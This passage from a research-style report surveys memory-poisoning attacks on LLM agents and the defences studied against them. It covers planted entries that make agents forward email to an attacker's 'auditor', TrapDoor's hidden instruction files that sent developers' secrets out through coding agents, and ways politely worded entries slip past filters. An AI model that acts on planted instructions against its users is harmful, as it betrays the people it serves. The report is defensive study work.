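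They ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each with Llama 3.1 8B and three larger models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the least affected because it treats memories as examples of past work instead of facts, though its rate still reached 63% with one model. A standard prompt injection, tested for comparison, got into memory about as often but almost never changed behaviour, except with ExpeL and, less often, MemoryOS.

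A user reading her agent's notes could hardly tell from the wording that the address was false. People change addresses, and a true note would look the same, so she would have to ask her colleague to check.

### How filters did

People can't check every note with a colleague, so developers would like a program to flag suspicious ones. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o each query sent to their agents and asked it to identify attacks. They tried one instruction that described the trick used in the health tests and another that only asked for anything that might be risky.

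| Agent | Attacks caught, specific instruction | Attacks caught, general instruction | Genuine queries flagged, general instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Health records, medications | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instruction worked very well against the attack it described but was useless against the others. The general instruction caught some attacks in every test, but in the patient test it also flagged 68% of genuine queries, possibly because questions about a named patient's data look risky in themselves.

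In the medication test, the filter could greatly reduce how much a human reviewer has to read. Suppose staff send 1,000 queries and one is an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, the filter flags about 60 genuine queries and has a 90% chance of flagging the attack. If the system deleted everything flagged, it would lose about 60 good records for each bad one. But a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each query could read the 61 flagged ones in about half an hour, whereas all 1,000 would take more than eight hours. In the patient test, the same filter would leave the reviewer about 680 queries to read.

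Filters that read stored entries often miss more than filters that read incoming queries. Wei and colleagues write that advanced language-model detectors miss 66% of poisoned memories. That figure comes from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), in which a model looked for suspicious plans among those an agent had retrieved from memory. It is an average across that benchmark's tests, so it isn't a fixed property of such detectors.

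Detection rates depend heavily on how a planted entry is worded. Torres and colleagues wrote their malicious messages in two styles, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. ChatGPT detected 85% of the messages in the first style but only 6% in the second. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, detected none in either style. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a language model detected every planted passage, but the passages contained openly commanding phrases, and the researchers warn that milder wording might evade detection.

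Another common filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and rejects the most improbable entries. This works against the odd strings of words that some attacks rely on. It works less well against *MemPoison* (2026), whose entries read more naturally, unless the operator sets the limit so strictly that the agent also loses useful memories. *MemMorph* (2026) plants false accounts of past experience to change which tools an agent chooses. A separate model that read the entries for meaning defended against it better than a filter of this kind or a trained classifier did. That model lowered attack success by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked on more than half of the tasks.

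Sunil and colleagues combined several checks into a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, which kept attacks out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them attacks, and gave every one the maximum score. A reviewer who saw those scores might have trusted the planted entries more than with no filter.

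The outside content that carries an attack can be easier to recognise than the memory it leaves. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model scan documents for hidden instructions before the assistant read them, and the best scanner located the malicious text with a score above 0.96. This fits their attack's design, since the document has to get the assistant to save something, while the saved memory only has to contain a preference. Scanning would help less with GhostWriter's polite emails, which contain little beyond the false fact itself.

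All of these results come from programs, and none measures how well people recognise planted entries. The closest evidence on people comes from document collections, where annotators missed most of the planted passages. Users might do better with notes about themselves, since they have information that a filter lacks, such as whether they have ever shown an interest in a brand. They would not have this advantage with a note about a colleague's address. A useful test would put one planted entry among about 30 genuine ones, then count how often users deleted it and how many genuine ones they deleted by mistake.

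### Recording where an entry came from

A label saying that the assistant saved the recipe preference while summarising a sauce company's page would probably reveal that it was planted, though the wording of the preference would not. The user would know at once that she hadn't said it. If a label showed that a new email address came from a stranger's message, she could also check its source without calling anyone.

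*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that attaches a signed trust label to each entry and links entries written by the agent to their source material. The links matter because agents often rewrite what they save. A summary of a malicious email is a genuine summary in the agent's own style, so it looks the same as a summary of a harmless one. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das describe a system that uses similar records to look for signs of coordination, such as many entries arriving together from the same writer, which someone reading one entry at a time would miss.

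A source record doesn't show that an entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised part of the system wrote the entry. If an attacker takes over a plug-in with permission to write to memory, its false entries will carry valid signatures. The same goes for an email from a colleague whose account the attacker controls.

Showing the source to the user reduces usefulness only a little. Refusing to save anything from outside reduces it much more, because an email assistant learns most deadlines and addresses from other people's messages. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a version of this rule by marking outside content as untrusted and telling the model not to form memories from it. This cut the share of false preferences stored from 99.8% to 4.6% with GPT-5.5, but only from 96.2% to 78.8% with DeepSeek. The mark protects the user only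 if the model follows the instruction. They also checked that two other defences, which relied on instructions alone, still let users save memories by direct request. That is the easiest case, and a harder one would be a user who asks the assistant to remember the renewal date in a contract she has just uploaded.

### Asking before a write

Like a "Memory updated" notice, a request for approval reaches the user while she still remembers the document or email. It helps most when it includes something she can check. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PerMIT, a system that asks the user to confirm an exact value and limits the approval to a particular tool. For a changed email address, such a request could show the full new address and ask whether the agent may use it to send email. A vaguer request, such as "Save this contact update?", would be quicker to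 read but much easier to approve by mistake.

Approval would probably not stop the recipe preference, because she agrees with it. It would not stop MINJA either, because the person asking the question is the attacker. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent saved a record only if its user considered the task successful, and the attacker could say that it was. In a shared store, someone other than a record's author would have to approve it.

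Some memory systems also make it hard to ask the user for approval at the right time. Pulipaka and colleagues note that products such as Mem0 can compile memories in a separate process after the conversation, when the user may have closed the document and left. The main drawback of asking for approval is that it often interrupts the user, though automatic checks could make most of the decisions. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes evaluating every write before the system stores it, so that a bad entry never reaches later sessions.

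### Checking entries against each other

Wei and colleagues designed A-MemGuard for entries that look harmless on their own. When a query comes in, the system retrieves several related memories and has the model work out separately what each one would lead it to do. If one memory leads to a different action from most of the others, the system sets that memory aside. It also stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson so that the agent can avoid repeating it. Unlike plain reading, this method tests an entry in the situation where it would take effect.

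A-MemGuard's developers report that it reduced attack success by over 95% with little loss of usefulness. *MAFIA* (2026) later tested A-MemGuard's published code on health-record agents under a different attack. It caught 72–81% of the planted records that the agents retrieved, but also flagged 41–48% of the genuine ones. At that rate, an agent that retrieves four genuine records would lose almost two of them. The researchers concluded that this false-alarm rate rules out using A-MemGuard as the only defence in their setting.

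The method also assumes that genuine entries outnumber planted ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the store with consistent false entries until they become the majority and the genuine entries look like the exceptions. *MemForm* (2026) notes that comparison is impossible when there is only one relevant record. Torres and colleagues add that comparison doesn't suit memories that are simple facts. If the agent has one old and one new address for a colleague, a majority vote can't determine which to use.

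Wei and colleagues assume that the victim cannot inspect or change the memory directly, so A-MemGuard works without the victim's help. This makes sense for a hospital's shared agent. But if the system silently sets an entry aside, an operator never learns that somebody tried to plant it. Showing flagged entries to a person would fix that, though with more than 40% false alarms, that person might soon stop reading them.

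### Allowing facts but not rules

A stricter approach is to allow information in memory but not instructions. An agent could store "the client's office is in Leeds" but not "copy this address on every email to the client". A reviewer could then simply look for instructions, since none should be there.

The defence that Torres and colleagues propose, AM-Sentry, includes a form of this rule. One part decides what the agent may save, at one of three levels of strictness. Another part checks memories as the agent retrieves them and drops instructions unless they come from a trusted source. At the middle level of strictness, a language model rates each entry, and the system calculates a vulnerability score from two of the ratings:

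*vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)*

*Type* is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. *Origin* runs from 1.0 for something the user said to 0 for an unknown source. The system rejects any entry that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction from an untrusted email, with an origin of 0.2, scores 0.8, so the system rejects it. A false change of address scores at most 0.1, even from an unknown source. A separate usefulness score might still keep it out, but an entry that the model rates as essential passes that test even if its source is completely untrusted.

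This probably helps explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the planted memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini. The strictest level also checks whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour or redirect its messages, and a second model checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. With those two models and DeepSeek, the strictest level admitted an average of 15%, compared with 84% for A-MAC, an existing filter that checks only whether a memory will be useful. With Llama, the strictest level admitted 77%. Adding the check at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

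Filtering made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues had the agents process a simulated working week, including genuine changes such as extended deadlines, and then tested what they remembered. For A-Mem, the score for matching the correct answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single simulated week may not show what a user would lose over a year, particularly a user whose stored preferences are rules, such as always replying in bullet points. AM-Sentry can keep those rules if it correctly identifies the user as their source, but a complete ban on rules would remove them.

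The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry, which can make a defence look much better. Pulipaka and colleagues improved the instructions given to Kimi K2.6 until it stored only 6.2% of the false preferences. When they let the attack adapt to the new instructions, the figure rose to 64.6%.

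## How long planted entries lasted and who found them

A planted entry that gets past a filter stays in the store until a person finds it or the software deletes it. The time it lasts in a real victim's account would be the best single measure of whether anyone inspects stored memory. Published reports of these attacks give many durations, but most of them measure something else.

### Three durations

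Researchers usually publish only the part of a flaw's lifetime that they observed, from their report to the developer's fix. This period was about three months for SpAIware and 81 days for ZombieAgent, and it measures how quickly OpenAI responded.

How long an entry can last depends on the memory store. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, while Bedrock Agents deletes a session summary after 30 days unless the operator changes the setting. Developers can shorten this lifetime without anyone reading the entries. In an interview with Help Net Security, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers behind MemoryTrap, recommends expiry dates for stored memories. A 30-day limit would remove a planted preference for a meal kit, but it would also remove the note that the user is vegetarian, unless the developer exempted notes the user had confirmed.

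Dwell time depends on what happens in one victim's store, and it can continue after the developer fixes the flaw. Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw from 1 January and plant an entry in a user's account on 1 March. The developer fixes the flaw on 1 April, and the user finds the entry on 1 October. The flaw was open for three months, but the dwell time was seven months. If the user had never checked her stored memories, the entry could have stayed for as long as she kept the account.

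### TrapDoor's packages and the files they left

In May 2026, attackers published malicious software packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, three sites from which programmers install shared code. The campaign, known as TrapDoor, mainly stole passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* counts 384 versions of 34 packages. It also describes how the npm packages planted instruction files for Claude Code and Cursor. The instructions were written in invisible characters, much as in Pillar Security's demonstration a year earlier. To a coding agent, they looked like a request for a routine security scan, but following them sent the developer's secrets to the attackers.

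According to Notebookcheck, the packages were public for a median of five minutes and 27 seconds before the security company Socket's scanner flagged them. Flagging a package would not have removed the planted CLAUDE.md from the project of a developer who had already installed it. The file's dwell time would have continued until the developer or a colleague found it, and none of the accounts of TrapDoor gives a date for such a discovery.

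Phoenix Security puts the start of the campaign on 19 May, three days before the date most early reports gave, so anyone who installed a package on the first day probably had no public warning for at least three days.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Store | Kind of case | Who could read the entry | Who found it, and how | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | ChatGPT saved memories | Demonstration | User | The researcher planted it | Flaw: about 3 months from report to fix |
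| Gemini delayed write | Saved Info list | Demonstration | User | The researcher planted it | Flaw: no fix recorded |
| Command memories | ChatGPT saved memories | Demonstration | User | The researchers planted it | Flaw: no dated fix |
| LayerX's forged request | ChatGPT memory | Demonstration | Presumably the user | The researchers planted it | Flaw: no fix recorded |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT saved memories | Demonstration | User, but not the email it pointed to | The researcher planted it | Flaw: 81 days from report to fix |
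| Summary buttons | Saved memories in several assistants | Real attempts, with no count of stored entries | User | Microsoft found the links by searching email | Practice: at least 7½ months old |
| Travel chatbot | Bedrock session summary | Demonstration | Operator | The researchers planted it | Lifetime: 30 days by default |
| Rule files with hidden text | Instruction file | Demonstration | The team, with an editor that displays the characters | The researchers planted it | Flaw: 50 days until GitHub's warning |
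| Windsurf | Agent's saved memories | Demonstration | User | The researcher planted it | Flaw: still open after about 3 months |
| MemoryTrap | Claude Code's notes | Demonstration | User | The researchers planted it | Flaw: fixed by April 2026 |
| devinism | OpenClaw instruction files | Real add-on, with no known victims | User | VirusTotal examined the marketplace | None |
| TrapDoor | Instruction files | Real campaign | Developer, with an editor that displays the characters | Security companies examined packages | Packages: median of 5½ minutes to detection |
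| PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison | Retrieval corpora | Demonstrations | Maintainers | The researchers planted the entries | None |

In none of these cases did a victim or operator open a memory store and find a planted entry. In the three real campaigns, defenders found the attack by examining links or packages. Discoveries by users may be missing partly because they go unreported. Microsoft and Socket publish what they find, but a user who deletes a strange line from her settings page has no reason to tell anybody.

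### Looking for a real dwell time

Incident databases don't supply the missing figure. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the campaign, *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), which describes what the malware stole but not how long its planted files survived. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning. A copy of that listing, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, gives the technique's status as "demonstrated", meaning it has worked in research or controlled settings, but the copy may be older than TrapDoor.

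Breach investigators haven't reported a dwell time for planted entries either. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) lists ways attackers used AI during the breaches and campaigns Google tracked, such as malware that had a victim's own AI tool search for passwords. Poisoned memory isn't on the list, and Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

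These disclosures, databases and breach reports contain no dwell times for planted entries in victims' stores. Companies may have private records of some.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* has "for months" in its headline, but the one-month delay it describes is hypothetical. In a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, an assistant saves a false claim about a travel agency from a web page and recommends the agency a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. Forcepoint made up the agency and the delay to explain how such an attack could work.

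Practitioners interviewed in November 2026 for IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* think attackers have rarely used memory poisoning so far. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says it is still mainly demonstrated by security researchers, which gives organisations time to prepare. The *ClawdPwned* audit of OpenClaw add-ons fits his view. Disclosure of sensitive information was the most common kind of attack in the malicious add-ons, at 92.4%, and an attacker who can steal a password immediately has little need to plant a memory entry and wait for it to take effect.

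But a threat analyst can count only the attacks that somebody notices. According to the same article, the effects of a poisoned memory may not become visible for weeks or months. If attackers had planted many entries but few victims had found them, analysts would still have few cases to report. Kasabji may well be right, but his impression is better evidence about attacks that are easy to notice than about those that are hard to notice.

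### From "it persisted" to "nobody looks"

Write-ups of demonstrations often describe the planted entry as surviving into later sessions without the user's knowledge. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* describes Unit 42's travel chatbot attack in nearly those words. The user in that test was one of the researchers, who knew exactly what was in the stored summary, so the test doesn't show whether users and operators check stored memory in practice.

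The survival of Rehberger's planted entry doesn't show whether ordinary ChatGPT users check their memory lists. The entry was in his own account, where nobody else could open the list, and he wanted to see what effect it had next. It would have survived whether ordinary users read their lists every morning and deleted anything odd or never opened them.

If a planted entry persists in a demonstration, the software didn't remove it automatically during the test. This means that removal depends on a person, but the demonstration doesn't show how often people remove such entries.

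The same observation in a stranger's account would be much more informative. Suppose one kind of user has a 50% chance each month of finding a planted entry, and another never looks. The entry would last six months with the first kind only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶), and with the second kind always. Finding a six-month-old entry in a real account would therefore be 64 times as likely if the user were the second kind. The percentages are invented to illustrate why one dated incident could add more to this question than another dozen demonstrations.

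### What happens over later sessions

Researchers can't measure how long a planted entry takes to be discovered in their own test systems, so they measure how long it keeps affecting an agent. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. In each test, the attacker's text appeared once, at the end of something the agent read, such as an email. The agent then did ordinary tasks, each in a new session, while its memory system saved and retrieved notes as usual.

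They compared five open-source memory systems, all using GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives results for tasks from a single field, after another model had improved the attacker's text for each system over several rounds. "Stored" means that at least part of the text's meaning entered the memory. The next two columns give shares of all later tasks. The last column gives the share of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once after the session that contained the text.

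| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the attacker's text every time but retrieved it in under a third of later tasks. Its search returns short facts about how things are related. Yang and colleagues examined one banking test in which the full instruction was in the store but not among the facts the search returned. Someone reading the store could have found it, but the agent's behaviour gave them no reason to look.

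In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four fields, the effect faded with four of the systems. With Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack, or over a month at one session a day. The effect probably lasted because Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the prompt.

An agent that already had a history was harder to influence. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agents acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks. The agent using Letta never acted on it, but the one using Memora did so at least once in 45% of sequences. A user of the Memora agent would have seen nothing wrong in about 19 out of 20 tasks and might have taken the remaining one for an ordinary mistake.

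The planted text also spread, because after an agent had acted on it, the record of that session could go into memory as a new entry. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved any of the attacker's text involved an entry that the agent had written or altered after the original attack. A user who deletes the first entry may therefore leave copies behind, and the attack lasts until she has found them all.

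### Why a dormant entry gives nothing away

A victim can discover a planted entry by reading the memory store or by noticing that her assistant is behaving oddly. But an entry can't affect an answer unless the software retrieves it and adds it to the prompt. Even if the software loads every entry, as ChatGPT did with its early list, a planted instruction can be written to take effect only when the user raises a particular subject or makes a particular request. Until then, the user may see nothing unusual.

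Suppose an attacker plants a preference for one airline and the user books a flight every six months. If the attack is equally likely to happen at any point between bookings, the entry will have no effect for three months on average. The user will then get a plausible recommendation and may take it.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, measuring separately whether an agent stored an instruction and whether it acted on it. Each test had four sessions, and the agent kept no conversation history between them. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection and save them. A forged memo in the collection required the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside "auditor". Two unrelated sessions followed. In the last, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies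 and draft a project update.

GPT-5.4 stored the forwarding rule in all 40 of its runs but sent nothing to the attacker in any of them. The user had asked only for a draft and hadn't supplied any news to put in it, so the model sent no email to anyone. A tester might have mistaken this for a refusal to follow the rule. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also sent nothing in 40 runs each, sent the email to the attacker in five and six runs out of 20, respectively.

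The one clue in the drafting sessions was GPT-5.4's final reply, which in 39 of the 40 runs mentioned the auditor's address as a rule that applied. A user who read the whole reply could have asked who the auditor was, but she might also have assumed the rule was company policy.

Leong's setup makes storage more likely than in everyday use, because the user asks the agent to save whatever rules it finds. The results were also sensitive to a small error in an earlier version of the study, where a bug made the memory tool save only a label and discard the rule. With the bug fixed, GPT-5.1 sent the email to the attacker in all ten runs. When Leong put the bug back into the same test on the same day, the model did so in none of ten.

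In Leong's main experiment, removing the agent's ability to recall its memories stopped the attack on eight of nine models. But in a further test on models hosted by Amazon, three models went back to the document collection, found the forged memo again and followed it, in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. The same might happen if a victim cleared the planted rule from memory but left the memo in place.

In a third study, a computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined how behaviour changes as an attack develops. They used 2,614 simulated attack sequences, described in an article republished by Stuff. The sequences covered four kinds of attack, including slow drift, in which an agent's behaviour shifts gradually, and backdoor triggers, which stay inactive until a particular event occurs. Both could get past tests that checked each step separately,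 and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

In some sequences, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect. A user who saw one strange answer and waited might be reassured by several normal ones. The article supports the claim that delay can hide an attack, but it gives no detection rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

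### A simple model of dwell time

With no measured dwell times, a rough model can at least show which assumptions matter most. Suppose a user opens her memory store in any given month with probability *q* and, if she opens it, recognises the planted entry with probability *r*. Her chance of finding it in that month is *qr*. If the chance is the same every month, the probability that she finds it in month *n* is (1 − *qr*)^(*n* − 1) × *qr*, and the expected dwell time is

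1 / (*qr*) months.

With *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, she has a 5% chance each month, and the expected dwell time is 20 months. Half of all entries would last at least 13 months, and 16% would still be there after three years. These inputs are illustrative, because the interviews and experiments described earlier don't provide monthly rates. They do suggest that few people look and that planted entries are hard to recognize.

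| Opens the store (*q*) | Recognises the entry (*r*) | Expected dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of months | 50% | 20 months |
| 20% of months | 50% | 10 months |
| 10% of months | 100% | 10 months |
| Every month | 50% | 2 months |
| Every month | 5% | 20 months |

A user who reads her list every month but recognises only one planted entry in 20 finds them no sooner than a user who rarely looks. Even a genuine dwell time of 20 months could therefore result from either neglect or a well-written entry. To tell which, an investigator would also need to know whether the victim had opened the list during that time.

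The model probably understates the longest dwell times. It assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the entry, but a user who has read an entry once and accepted it will most likely accept it again. It also assumes that all users check equally often. A 10% monthly rate could mean that one user in ten checks every month and the other nine never do. An entry would then last two months on average in the first user's account, while in the other nine accounts it would last until something other than a routine check exposed it. In the campus interviews, 35 of 40 people had never opened the memory panel, which fits this uneven pattern better.

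Notices and strange answers would shorten dwell time. If they gave the user a separate 5% chance each month of discovering a planted entry, the expected dwell time would fall from 20 months to about ten. Automatic expiry would have a larger effect. Under a 30-day limit, the user in the first row would find 5% of planted entries, and the other 95% would expire unread.

### Network intrusions, where people do look

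Companies employ staff and buy software to find intruders in their networks, so intrusion figures indicate how long intruders go undetected (the dwell time) when somebody is looking for them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outsider told it in 34%, and the attackers told it in the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom.

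According to a news report on the findings reposted by longform.social, the median was nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them.

Intruders who try to stay hidden last much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers install on network equipment, averaged 393 days. Security software often can't run on that equipment, and the groups that use BRICKSTORM are unusually skilled, which both help explain the difference. The 393-day figure is also an average rather than a median, so a few cases lasting years could have raised it.

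If we again assume that the chance of discovery stays constant, a median of 14 days corresponds to a 77% chance of discovery within a month, and a median of 122 days to about 16%. The invented user's chance in the model is 5%. Her position is more like that of a company with BRICKSTORM on its equipment than that of a company with a well-monitored network, because no security team reads her memory list and no ransom demand alerts her to a planted preference.

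Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that someone found, so the true dwell times are probably longer. A published dwell time for planted memories would be biased in the same way, perhaps more strongly, because an entry with no noticeable effect may never be counted.

Long dwell times also mean that logs can expire before anyone finds a planted entry. Mandiant warns that companies often keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to trace how a year-old intrusion began. In the model's first row, 86% of planted entries would still be undiscovered after three months. An operator with 90-day logs who found one of them later could read the entry but would no longer have the log of the session that created it.
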